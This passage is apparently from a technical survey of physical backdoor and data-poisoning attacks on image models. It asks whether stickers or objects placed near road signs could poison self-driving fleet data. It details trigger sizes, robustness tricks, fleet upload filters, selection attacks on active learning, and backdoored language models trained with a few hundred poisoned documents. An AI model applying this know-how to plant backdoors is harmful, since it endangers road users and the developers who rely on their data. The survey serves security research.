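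In VGG16, an earring on the face worked as well as sunglasses, but sunglasses on the neck worked much less well. In DenseNet, by contrast, sunglasses on the neck succeeded every time, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 98% to 82%. With the bandana, it fell to 64%.

Wenger and colleagues think that a network which makes little use of the trigger instead learns another feature the poisoned photographs share, the volunteers' faces. It would then label some volunteers as the target even when they wear no trigger. The supplement supports this explanation, since the wrong labels on ordinary photographs tended to be the target's name. Such errors also raise the measured success rate, because the network labels those volunteers as the target whether or not the trigger is present. The high DenseNet figures are therefore weak evidence that the network had learned the off-face trigger.

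An attacker who poisons road recordings could have the same problem. If all the falsely labelled clips came from one junction, a network might learn to recognise the junction by its buildings and trees and ignore the planted object. The model would then fail at that one junction, whether or not the object was there.

### Objects beside a sign

A traffic cone at the foot of a stop sign sits next to the sign, much as an earring sits next to the face. The cone would have little effect on a network that recognises signs mostly by their faces, and software that crops the image to the sign before classifying it might remove the cone. A sticker on the sign is a more reliable choice for an attacker, though it is also easier for a road crew to notice and remove.

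It is unclear how far the earring result applies to driving models. Wenger and colleagues fine-tuned only the last two layers of their networks. The earlier layers had been trained to distinguish faces, which did little to make them represent anything beside a face. A driving model that processes the whole road scene has to represent objects all over the image, so it might learn a trigger beside a sign more readily, but these face experiments cannot show whether it would.

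The trigger's position within the image can matter too, even when its position relative to the sign stays the same. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), moving a digital trigger by two or three pixels after training cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, found a similar weakness in an object detector. They pasted a patch into the top-left corner of the training images and labelled every object in those images "person". When they tested the patch at 144 positions across the image, the average success rate was about 4%. Close to the original corner, a patch 50 pixels wide succeeded 51.3% of the time.

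Varying the training images largely overcomes this. Liu and colleagues photographed a real mug from several angles and pasted it into training images at different sizes and positions. The mug then activated the backdoor anywhere in the image. Wenger and colleagues' training images varied in a similar way, but less, because people wear things slightly differently and the training software shifted and rotated the photographs.

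A scene-only attacker would get variety in the trigger's size and position without extra effort. As a car approaches a sign, a sticker on the sign grows larger and moves across the frame, and other cars film it from other lanes. A trigger fixed to one spot in the image is probably among the least serious difficulties in poisoning a fleet's data. An object's distance from the sign is harder to overcome, because it stays the same in every recording.

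### Attackers with fewer resources

In their main experiment, Wenger and colleagues let the attacker poison photographs of everyone the network had to recognise. They also tested a weaker attacker, such as a dishonest crowdworker who supplies only part of the data. For this test, they combined photographs of their ten volunteers with those of 65 public figures from an existing dataset. The attacker controlled the volunteers' photographs, poisoned a quarter of them, and chose a public figure as the target. If all 75 people had similar numbers of photographs, about 3% of the training set would have been poisoned.

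The attack still succeeded every time with sunglasses. Its success rate was 99% with the filled-in tattoo, 98% with the bandana and 97% with the outline tattoo. The rate dropped to 85% with dot stickers, varying widely between targets, and to 68% with white tape. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was at least 96% for every trigger. An attacker can therefore target a class without touching its genuine pictures, provided they can put that class's label on their own pictures.

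Some attackers might be unable to photograph people wearing the object. To test this case, Wenger and colleagues photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out with software, and pasted them onto clean portraits. They trained on these edited images and tested on volunteers wearing the real objects. The real objects activated the backdoor about as reliably as the pasted ones.

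This seems to contradict Doan and colleagues' finding that synthetic triggers transfer poorly to real traffic signs. According to *BadDet+*, they addressed the problem by adding images of real triggers to the training data. Both results can be right, because the portraits were mostly frontal and well lit, and the cut-out photograph of the actual sunglasses sits where a person would wear them. A sign filmed from a moving car varies much more in apparent size, angle and lighting.

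### Ready-made triggers in public datasets

The face photographs took months to collect, which discourages other researchers from running similar experiments. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, therefore searched existing collections for suitable pictures. Many public images show two or more objects together, such as a guitarist in jeans. If jeans appear with enough different things, they can serve as a physical trigger without anyone having to place them in the scene.

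The method treats a dataset as a graph. Each class of object is a point, and a line connects two classes that appear in the same image, weighted by the number of such images. A well-connected class makes a good trigger because it appears with many other classes, and often with each. The researchers used standard measures of a point's importance in a graph to find candidate triggers.

The researchers then had to choose which classes to poison. Suppose the trigger is jeans, and guitars, motorcycles and helmets all appear with it, but motorcycles and helmets also appear with each other. The network might then associate the false label with the helmet. To avoid this, the software ignores rare combinations and searches the classes that appear with the trigger for a large group that seldom appear with each other. The researchers kept only sets with at least five classes, each with 200 clean images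 and 50 containing the trigger.

The search found many candidate triggers in both ImageNet and Open Images, a collection whose annotations list the objects in each picture. In Open Images, jeans could serve as a trigger for guitars, umbrellas, skateboards and horses, among others. In ImageNet, a chain-link fence could serve as a trigger for tigers, cougars and pickup trucks.

None of these sets contained a working backdoor as it stood. A tiger behind a fence had the label "tiger", a pickup truck behind a fence had the label "pickup truck", and so on for many different objects, so the fence was not associated with any one label. To create the backdoor, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave all the pictures containing the trigger the same false label.

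After this relabelling, at an injection rate of 20%, networks trained on the Open Images sets gave the attacker's answer for 68% of pictures with the trigger, compared with 0% for networks without a backdoor. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 79% to 72%. When the researchers skipped the step that separates classes which appear together, the attack succeeded on only 63% of pictures with the trigger, and clean accuracy was 58%. Street scenes also contain many objects that appear together, so other objects would similarly interfere with a planted one.

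The attacker in this experiment changes the labels and leaves the scene alone, which is almost the reverse of what a scene-only attacker does. The method also selects objects that appear with as many classes as possible, whereas correct-label poisoning would need an object that appears with only one class.

### The role of the false labels

Every successful attack in these experiments used false labels. With correct labels, the volunteers' photographs would have been useless to the attacker. All ten people wore the bandana, so it would have appeared under all ten names and would not have helped the network identify the wearer. An annotator who knew the volunteers would have had little trouble recognizing them in sunglasses or with tape on their faces.

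A correct-label version would require only one volunteer to wear the bandana during training and someone else to put it on afterwards. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wenger and colleagues tried this, although a later face-recognition study did examine physical triggers with correct labels. The researchers took or selected every poisoned picture themselves and put it straight into the training set. None of them left an object in view of someone else's camera to see whether pictures of it would be used to train a model.

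## Whether a trigger survives the camera

A planted object works only if cameras capture it clearly twice, first in the footage used to train the model and again, perhaps months later, when a car running the new model approaches the object or another like it. A scene-only attacker controls neither camera, whereas in the face-recognition experiments the researchers took both sets of photographs themselves, mostly at close range.

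If the sticker on a stop sign is too small or too blurred to make out in the training recordings, the result depends on the label. Recordings labeled "stop" become ordinary clean examples, and the attack has no effect. If the label is "speed limit", the model trains on what look like plain stop signs with a false label. It may then misread ordinary stop signs, which a developer would probably notice. A failure at the second capture, when a car running the trained model passes the sign, matters less to the attacker, because that car reads the sign correctly and the attacker can wait for another.

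Images also reach the model by different routes during driving and training. In a car, they go from the camera to the network within a fraction of a second, usually after some resizing or cropping. Training recordings must first be stored and uploaded, so manufacturers have a reason to compress them. A trigger that is clear in the live image could therefore be smeared in the copy that developers train on.

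In most published experiments, software pasted the trigger into the training images, so a camera captured the real object only when the trained model was tested. These experiments show whether a real object can activate a backdoor, but they provide little evidence about whether a passing car's recording of the object could plant one.

### How many pixels a sticker covers

Distance matters most simply because it makes the trigger smaller. For an object facing the camera, the width in pixels is

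$$s = \frac{f\,W}{Z}$$

where $W$ is the object's real width, $Z$ is its distance from the camera and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. To get $f$, divide the focal length of the lens by the width of one pixel on the sensor. A 6 mm lens over pixels 3 micrometres wide has a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

With that camera, a 10 cm sticker is $2{,}000 \times 0.1 / 35 \approx 6$ pixels wide at 35 metres and 20 pixels wide at 10 metres. Networks often process a smaller copy of the image, so the last column of the table shows the sticker's width in a copy with half the original width and height.

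| Distance | Time to reach the sign at 50 km/h | Stop sign, 75 cm | Sticker, 10 cm | Sticker in halved image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 3.6 s | 30 pixels | 4 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 35 m | 2.5 s | 43 pixels | 6 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 20 m | 1.4 s | 75 pixels | 10 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 10 m | 0.7 s | 150 pixels | 20 pixels | 10 pixels |

If a car approaches the sticker at a steady speed, from 60 metres away to 10 metres away, the sticker is less than 10 pixels wide in 80% of the frames, even before any resizing.

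Some systems find the sign first, crop the image to it and enlarge the crop to a fixed size. The sticker then takes up about 13% of the sign's width at any distance. But enlarging the crop can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

A trigger has no general minimum size in pixels. Liu and colleagues trained a detector on images 640 pixels wide with a pasted trigger 50 pixels wide, then resized the trigger in the test images. The attack succeeded 87% of the time at the original size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. They explain that a detector shrinks the image in stages, so a very small trigger can disappear before the final layers.

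The 10 cm sticker shrinks from 50 pixels across to 10 when the camera's distance from it increases from 4 metres to 20. A model that learned the sticker only from close-up pictures might therefore not respond until the car was almost at the sign.

A trigger is more likely to work if it appears at several sizes in the training data. *BadDet+* reports tests of an earlier attack that makes objects disappear from a detector's output. The attack succeeded 32% to 38% of the time, depending on the detector, when the triggers in training were all one size, and 55% to 80% of the time when their sizes were random. However, the detector on which the attack's success rate rose most also became noticeably worse on clean images. The researchers pasted all of these triggers into the images with software.

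### Angle, light and motion

A flat sticker also appears narrower from the side, shrinking to half its full width at 60 degrees from straight on. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports tests with a real trigger at distances of 1 to 5 metres and angles of 15 to 165 degrees, with 100 consecutive frames for each region. Backdoors trained on one fixed pattern became much less reliable as the distance and angle changed. When the researchers used an image generator to put varied versions of the trigger into the training images, a real basketball activated the backdoor. A ball is a favourable choice, though, because it has the same outline from every side.

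Lighting can hide a trigger or make it look like something else. Xu and colleagues found that their laser spots failed when they were too bright or too dim. In one case, an overexposed blue spot looked like a slanted arrow, and the model's output was a different sign with such an arrow on it. A sticker's own brightness matters less than a laser's, but glare, shadow and headlights all change how it looks.

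Motion blur depends on how fast the sign moves across the image. For a sign a distance $X$ to the side of a car travelling straight at speed $v$, that speed is roughly

$$\frac{f\,X\,v}{Z^2}$$

pixels per second. At 50 km/h, with the same camera and a sign 3 metres to the side, the sign moves at about 830 pixels per second when it is 10 metres ahead. An exposure of 10 milliseconds would smear it by about 8 pixels, or 40% of the sticker's width. At 35 metres, the smear would be less than a pixel. So blur is worst at the distances where the sticker is otherwise easiest to see. An exposure of 1 millisecond would nearly eliminate it, which suggests that blur is mainly a problem in poor light, when cameras need longer exposures.

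Sensor noise is worse in poor light, but compression affects daytime recordings too. JPEG, for example, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards some of the fine variation within each block. A sticker 6 pixels wide is narrower than one block.

### Small changes to a pasted trigger

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested how closely a trigger has to match the one used in training, in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* and the shorter *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*. They used images of 32 by 32 pixels and pasted a black-and-grey square of 3 by 3 pixels into the same corner of a quarter of the training images, which they gave false labels. Moving the square by two or three pixels in the test images more than halved the attack's success rate. Darkening its grey pixels also cut the rate sharply, while brightening them made little difference.

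The researchers then changed whole test images, as a defender might. Flipping the images left to right reduced the attack's success rate on one network from 100% to 1.1%. Shrinking them by four pixels and filling the gap with a black border reduced it to 1.6%.

Li and colleagues restored the attack by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training. The success rate then stayed at 100% whether or not they flipped or shrank the test images. They also printed some pictures with the trigger and photographed them from near and far. The network trained on the flipped and shrunk images assigned the attackers' label to every published photograph, while the ordinary backdoored network classified them all correctly. They published only a few photographs and did not report a success rate for this physical test.

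When there were fewer poisoned images, variation made the attack less successful on unchanged images. For the correct-label attack by Turner and colleagues, it lowered the success rate on those images from 95.6% to 86.0%, but raised it on shrunken images from 3.7% to 90.9%.

The sharp drops probably overstate how fragile a planted object would be. Li and colleagues randomly cropped their training images, as developers commonly do, but pasted the trigger in afterwards. The square therefore always occupied the same pixels, and the network was never trained on it in any other position. A real sticker is already in the image when a developer crops or flips it, so the sticker moves with the rest of the scene.

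Attacks that rely on subtle edits may not survive image processing. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) note in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* that randomly resizing images twice defeats an earlier attack on object detectors that used correctly labeled training images.

### Simulating difficult conditions during training

Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, applied the same idea to real objects on real faces. They photographed people wearing a trigger, gave the photographs a false name and added them to the training set of a network that recognised 100 people. In each round of training, every poisoned photograph had a 50% chance of going through five simulated changes:

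- **Distance:** scaling the image to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its size
- **Angle:** turning the face horizontally or vertically by up to 90 degrees
- **Rotation:** tilting the image in its own plane
- **Lighting:** changing the brightness
- **Noise:** adding random variation to the pixels

The researchers then took new photographs in simple conditions and in complex ones, which combined difficulties such as awkward angles and poor lighting. They repeated each attack with five target people, using 20 photographs per setting. The table gives the average success rates.

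| Trigger | Simple, without simulated changes | Simple, with them | Complex, without them | Complex, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Black triangle on forehead | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Black-framed glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |
| Black square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |

In complex conditions, the attack nearly always failed without the simulated changes and usually worked with them. Adding more poisoned photographs did not make up for leaving out the changes. For one target person, 50 poisoned photographs produced a 15% success rate in complex conditions without the changes and 90% with them.

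The target person had 100 genuine training photographs and 50 false ones, so a third of the pictures under that name were false, although Xue and colleagues describe the 50 as 0.5% of the training data. They also don't report testing each change separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from distance, angle or lighting.

The attacker here also needs to control more than the scene. Someone has to set the false labels, and applying the simulated changes only to the poisoned images requires control of the training procedure. A developer who varied the brightness and size of all training images would unknowingly do part of this work. However, the experiment simulates a narrow range of distances for a road. A sticker appears 3.5 times as wide at 10 metres as at 35 metres, while the largest scaling in the experiment is 1.5 times the smallest.

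### Blurred, compressed and noisy test images

Wenger and colleagues tested image quality separately from distance and angle. They degraded the test photographs for their backdoored face-recognition networks in three ways: blurring them with filters up to 40 pixels wide, compressing them as JPEGs at increasingly low quality, and adding increasing amounts of random noise.

The two larger triggers, sunglasses and the bandana, still activated the backdoor even when the degradation noticeably reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary faces. With some of the smaller triggers, the attack's success rate fell along with the accuracy. A backdoor can therefore be at least as robust to poor image quality as the model's normal function, provided the trigger is large in the picture.

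That condition is hard to meet on a road. The photographs were 224 pixels on each side, and sunglasses cover much of a face. A blur that leaves sunglasses recognisable could erase a sticker that is 6 pixels wide in the image.

Wenger and colleagues degraded only the test images, so their network learned the trigger from good photographs and was tested on bad ones. With fleet data, a network could instead learn from compressed recordings and then encounter the trigger in a sharper live image. Wenger and colleagues did not test that case, and their results do not show that a backdoor would form at all if the training images were as poor as the worst test images.

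### Would fleet recordings make a trigger more robust?

These experiments give some reason to think a physical trigger would still work after being filmed. Varied training images made triggers more reliable in almost every test. A fleet would supply that variety automatically, while an attacker who edits files has to simulate it. Different cars would film the same sticker from several lanes, in sun and rain, and at every distance along the approach.

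The closest evidence comes from an attack that used unedited photographs taken for other purposes. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used an arrangement of objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead, as the trigger. They found 1,779 images with this arrangement in a public collection of 118,287 training images and changed only the labels, for example from "person" to "stop sign". They then used a phone to film people with umbrellas from all sides, at distances of 1 to 17 metres, in light ranging from indoor to strong outdoor. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time.

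Ordinary pictures can therefore plant a backdoor that works in new and varied conditions, at least when the poisoned images have false labels. But a person with an umbrella is far larger than a sticker. Zhao and colleagues also credit the result to the trigger's geometry, arguing that the relative positions of two objects change less with light and viewpoint than colours and patterns do. *Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also uses interactions between objects as triggers and reports that the attack works in physical settings. The umbrella experiment does not show how much of the robustness came from the varied photographs and how much from the kind of trigger.

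Ma and colleagues used a simpler object, a blue T-shirt that cost about $3.50. They built the poisoned training data from 552 photographs to make a detector miss any person near the shirt, and tested the attack on 19 videos with about 11,800 frames. For three detectors that find and classify objects in a single step, the average success rate exceeded 98% in nearly all of the six general scenarios. Of the conditions they varied, distance and lighting had the most effect, because they determine how well the camera captures the shirt. Faster R-CNN, the two-step design that Gu and colleagues had backdoored, was harder to attack. Poisoned data alone did not work well on it, even when it made up 3% of the training set, so Ma and colleagues also had to alter the training procedure.

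Fleet footage may also be less effective at teaching a model the trigger. A sticker at one junction always has the same sign, pole and buildings around it, and cars approach it along the same few paths. Hundreds of clips would vary in light and weather but much less in viewing angle and background. Many frames would show the sticker too small to be useful, and neighbouring frames of a clip are almost identical. The laser experiment supports this, since real photographs were less useful for training than drawn spots that varied more in appearance.

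Natural variety would probably help a large trigger that many cars film at close range, and do little for a small one. A direct test would poison one model with vehicle recordings of a real object and another with the same number of images with the object pasted in, then compare the two models on the road. A search in early December 2026 found no such experiment.

### Tests with cameras on vehicles

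Several studies have tested whether triggers still activate backdoors in footage from vehicles. Doan and colleagues filmed real triggers from moving cars and flying drones for *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. Their public dataset, *DriveByFlyBy*, covers traffic sign and vehicle detection in more than 40 scenarios, with four kinds of trigger. In their demonstration videos, a trigger makes a detector report cars as motorcycles. An earlier study, *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), used cameras on a ground robot and on a test vehicle running Baidu's Apollo driving software.

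More recent work has mostly reused existing footage or used phone cameras. *BadDet+*, from January 2026, includes tests on Doan and colleagues' photographs of real signs. It reports that its attack transfers better from pasted to real triggers than earlier attacks did, but it assumes the attacker controls the training procedure. The ink and umbrella experiments both used phone cameras. *BadDepth* (2025) reports physical attacks in several weather conditions on models that estimate distance from a single driving image, and acknowledges that its trigger is conspicuous.

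Backdoors can activate much less often on roads than in software. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), real traffic cones activated a backdoor in 57% of 100 images taken by day and night on closed roads, and in 45% to 49% after software added rain, blur or obstructions. The researchers expected a lower rate than in simulation because they had not retrained the model on real-world images of the cones. A scene-only attacker would have to plant the backdoor with such images, but in these studies vehicle cameras appear to have supplied only the images that activated a backdoor, not the ones that planted it.

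## Which recordings a fleet keeps and how many poisoned ones are enough

Even a clear recording of a planted object can't affect training unless it leaves the car, and most recordings don't. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026), an overview of how vehicles collect training data, reports that a fleet can record, transmit and process only a fraction of what its sensors capture. Most of the rest would be of little use anyway, because nearly all of it shows ordinary driving rather than rare or dangerous situations.

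Customers' cars send back especially little. According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, its cars do not record continuously, and by default they process camera images on board. Two kinds of recording can leave the car. After a collision or an airbag deployment, the car automatically sends a clip. If the owner has agreed to share data, it can also send "fleet learning" clips, which Tesla uses to improve its driving software. Both kinds are limited to 30 seconds. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* adds that the company collects these clips "only in limited scenarios".

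According to Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023), the clearly marked test cars that Tesla owns and operates record images and video whenever they are in use and send the files to Tesla's servers. A test car that passes a sticker is therefore much more likely than a customer's car to send Tesla an image of it, but there are presumably far fewer test cars.

### Tesla's patented upload filter

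*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a European patent granted to Tesla in May 2025, gives an unusually detailed public description of an upload filter. Developers often find that their driving network handles some situation poorly, such as the exit of a tunnel, and the patent addresses their need for more examples of it.

The developers first gather a small set of labelled images, perhaps 100 or 1,000, with and without tunnel exits. They run these through a copy of the driving network, which processes an image in a series of layers. An intermediate layer outputs a list of numbers that summarises what the image contains. The developers train a small classifier on these lists to distinguish tunnel exits from everything else. The classifier can be small because the driving network has already extracted most of the features it needs.

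In its simplest form, the classifier computes a score

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

where $h(x)$ is the intermediate layer's output for the image $x$, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length (1,024 numbers in one example) and $b$ is a constant. In Karpathy's examples, scores run from −1 to 1, and a score above a threshold such as 0.5 means that the image probably shows a tunnel exit.

The company then sends the classifier to its cars wirelessly, without changing the driving software. Karpathy writes that a fleet could begin collecting examples within minutes. A car might store 50 to 100 of these classifiers for different objects and situations, and run 20 to 40 of them at a time.

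Besides a high score, developers can require an upload to meet conditions on the car's location, the time of day, the weather, the type of road, or whether the driver has just switched off an automated feature. Some conditions are meant to reduce duplicates. In one example, a car captures data at most once every 30 minutes, and only after at least 20 minutes of driving. In another, the system keeps only the highest-scoring recording from the same location in the past 10 minutes.

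The car compresses the recordings that pass and sends them to a server, along with details such as the location and the score. A person or a more accurate model can then check that each recording shows a tunnel exit and discard those that don't. Once the rest are labelled, the developers add them to the training data, train a new driving network and send it to the cars.

Karpathy calls the small classifier a "trigger classifier", but the name is unrelated to backdoor triggers. It selects whatever the developers have asked for. If they want stop signs, a sign with a small sticker should score about as high as a plain one, so the sticker doesn't need to raise the score. If they want tunnel exits, images of the stickered sign will reach the server only if it appears in the background of a tunnel exit, however many cars drive past it. Someone at the roadside can't see which classifiers are running.

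When several cars upload recordings from the same place, for instance because something is blocking a slip road, the server can instruct other cars nearby to send recordings too, even ones that score below the threshold. Karpathy explains that a classifier trained on few examples will miss an object from some angles, and the missed views are useful for training. This feature could help an attacker, because a planted object that passed the filter a few times might then end up in many more recordings, from more varied angles.

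Tesla filed this patent in 2019, based on a US application from 2018, and may have changed the system since or never built it in this form. The time limits in the patent are example settings.

### What other fleets collect

Other manufacturers also describe selective collection, but in less detail. In January 2026, Volkswagen began extending a data programme from Germany to around 40 European countries, according to CleanTechnica's *Learning from Data* (2026). Volkswagen Group states that automatic emergency braking, full braking by the driver or a sudden swerve can cause a car to send data, including camera images of its surroundings. Owners must consent, and the cars do not transmit continuously. Under these rules, a stickered sign would enter the data only if one of these events happened within view of it, so a busy but uneventful junction might contribute nothing.

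Volkswagen Group also builds high-resolution maps from anonymised data that its cars collect. Mapping needs data from ordinary stretches of road, which would suit an attacker better, but the group does not say whether this data includes camera images.

Rivian, an American electric-vehicle maker, says its cars send "pre-tagged instances" to its servers, where software organises and labels them. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, as saying that the company's data policy identifies "important and interesting events" for training. According to Rivian's *What choices do I have regarding my vehicle cameras?*, owners of its second-generation vehicles can choose whether to share images from the exterior cameras.

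Robotaxi companies own their vehicles and don't need a customer's consent, but they still have to choose which recordings to keep. A patent granted in August 2025 to Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business, describes a central system that sends vehicles rules for collecting data. The patent, *Systems and techniques for prioritizing collection and offload of autonomous vehicle data* (Niu and Gaikaiwari, 2025), focuses on which data a vehicle should collect and transfer first.

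Kannan (2026) reports in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that Motional, another developer of driverless cars, selected 105 hours of driving from 10,000 hours of recordings for one dataset, or about 1%. The company wanted rare situations, including road debris, animals and "unclassified objects". An odd planted object might fit that description well. But people and models verified the 20,000 selected clips, so a reviewer would also have had a chance to notice the object.

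A search in early December 2026 found no comparable description from a delivery-robot company.

### Selection by novelty and uncertainty

Reis and colleagues divide selection rules into those that judge a recording by its own content and those that compare it with data developers already have. The table lists the main kinds. Its last column is inferred from how each rule works, since nobody appears to have tested the rules on planted objects.

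| Rule | What it selects | Likely effect on a stickered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Moments when a signal crosses a limit, such as hard braking | Upload only if the event happens nearby |
| Semantic | A chosen object or scene, such as a tunnel exit | Upload if the developers want stop signs, with or without stickers |
| Error-based | Moments when observed behaviour differs from what the system expected | Upload if the sticker makes the software misjudge the sign |
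| Novelty | Recordings unlike those already in the dataset | More likely at first, then less likely as similar clips accumulate |
| Uncertainty | Recordings that the current model finds hard to interpret | More likely if the sticker confuses the model |

Selection by uncertainty is common in research on active learning, in which developers save money by labelling only the images from which they expect a model to learn most. They run the current model on every unlabelled image and choose the ones it is least sure about. A standard measure is the entropy of the model's output,

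$$H(x) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $k$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share.

Suppose a model gives a plain stop sign probabilities of 98% for "stop", 1% for "speed limit" and 1% for "warning". The entropy is about 0.11 (using natural logarithms). If a sticker changes the probabilities to 50%, 40% and 10%, the entropy rises to 0.94, and a developer who labels the highest-entropy images first will label the stickered sign before the plain one. Two simpler measures give the same order here. "Least confidence" uses only the highest probability (98% against 50%), and "margin" uses the gap between the top two (97 percentage points against 10).

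An unusual object could therefore be more likely to enter the training data than the plain sign behind it. The difference depends on how badly the object confuses the current model, and an ordinary sticker may not confuse it much. For example, Gu and colleagues' clean network still recognised most signs that had a yellow square stuck on them.

Selecting recordings by uncertainty also tends to pick, without help from an attacker, the kind of difficult images that Turner and colleagues' correct-label attack depended on. An image of a stickered sign in fog or low sun could be one of them.

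The advantage probably wouldn't last. Once developers have labelled some clips of the stickered sign and retrained the model, it should recognise the sign more confidently, so similar clips would stop standing out. People who label the clips might also wonder why the same sticker keeps appearing.

### An attack on active learning

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, tested whether an attacker can exploit uncertainty-based selection. They used three public collections of small images, showing clothing (Fashion-MNIST), animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and house numbers (SVHN). They trained a model on clean images, then built a pool of unlabelled images corrupted with effects such as noise until the model misclassified them.

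In each of ten rounds, the researchers used the selection rule to choose 1% of the pool, labelled those images correctly, and trained the model further. By the end, they had labelled 10% of the pool.

The attacker in this study can read the model's parameters and edit some images before they enter the pool, but can't change any labels. The attacker picks images that the model is uncertain about and that truly belong to the target class, then adds a trigger to them. In the more successful version of the attack, the trigger is a faint wave pattern across the whole image. Software then tries random changes in noise, blur, brightness and contrast, keeps the version with the highest entropy, and repeats this search up to 15 times.

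The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when 0.5% of the images in the pool carry the wave pattern. "Selected" means the share of poisoned images the rule had chosen by the last round.

| Selection rule | Selected, without search | Selected, with search | Attack success, without search | Attack success, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
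| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

The highest attack success rate was 94% across all the settings, which included other datasets and a poisoned share of 1%. A second type of trigger, based on Turner and colleagues' method, was much weaker. In one comparison, its success rate stayed at around 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

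The figures of 0.5% and 1% are shares of the unlabelled pool, and the model never trained on most of that pool. If the rule selects 89.4% of the poisoned images but only 10% of the pool as a whole, the poisoned share of the newly labelled images is

$$\frac{0.5\% \times 0.894}{10\%} \approx 4.5\%$$

Selection thus made the poison about nine times as concentrated, so the model trained on a much larger share of poison than the attack seems to need. All the poisoned images belonged to one of the ten classes. If the other labelled images were spread evenly across the classes, almost a third of the new images in that class would have been poisoned.

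Someone who can only place objects in a scene can use little of this method, because the search for uncertain versions edits image files and the wave pattern covers the whole picture. The method also requires access to the exact model that selects the images. When Zhi and colleagues tried their poisoned images on models with a different design or different random starting values, the rates of selection and attack success fell to about what random selection would give. Images that confuse one model often don't confuse another, even an equally accurate one.

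The results without the search are closer to what a planted object might achieve, although the attacker still chose and edited the images. These results vary widely. With the second type of trigger, entropy-based selection chose 85% of the poisoned house numbers but only 2% of the poisoned clothing, a smaller share than random selection would have. A trigger can therefore make an image more or less likely to be selected, and an attacker without access to the model couldn't tell which.

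### Does the share or the number matter?

A few hundred poisoned clips are a tiny share of a dataset of millions, but the small share protects the manufacturer only if a backdoor's success depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

One reason to think that the number of poisoned images matters more than their share is that clean images without the trigger do little to undo what a network learns from the poisoned ones. A developer who doubles the clean data halves the poisoned share, but the network still trains on the same number of examples that link the trigger to the false label. It also trains on few clean images that contradict those examples by showing a similar object with a true label.

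The best evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase.

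The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of its training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference.

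No experiment of this scale seems to exist for images, and the smaller ones are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attack needed a far smaller share of poisoned images than Wenger and colleagues' did. But neither team varied the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned images fixed, which is necessary to separate the two explanations.

The figure of 250 documents shouldn't be applied to road recordings. Souly and colleagues' attacker wrote both the trigger and the gibberish that followed it, which amounts to controlling the label. The trigger phrase was identical every time, whereas a sticker changes in size, angle and brightness from frame to frame. The text around the phrase differed in every document, so nothing else reliably predicted the gibberish. In 250 clips of one junction, the buildings and road markings would predict the label as well as the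 sticker would.

Souly and colleagues also found that the backdoors weakened with continued training on clean text. They studied only a few simple behaviours and did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a finished product.

Poisoning a very small share of the training data has worked with images as well. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier attacks that succeeded with as little as 0.001% of the data, on models trained on uncurated web data. The paper itself is about how an attacker would get poisoned images into such a dataset.

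Many web datasets are lists of image addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, and anyone who buys one of these domains can put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

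Like a scene-only attacker, the buyer of a lapsed website can't change the labels, which here are captions. Because the captions were written before the buyer changes the images, replacing a picture of a dog with one of a cat makes a true caption false. A car manufacturer, however, labels a recording after the car has made it, so changing the scene changes what an honest labeller will write.

The buyer also knows exactly which addresses developers will download, because the list is public. Carlini and colleagues think this is what makes their attack practical, since attackers in earlier work had to guess which parts of the web a dataset would include. Someone placing a sticker has to guess which junctions, days and types of scene a manufacturer will want.

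### Near-duplicate recordings

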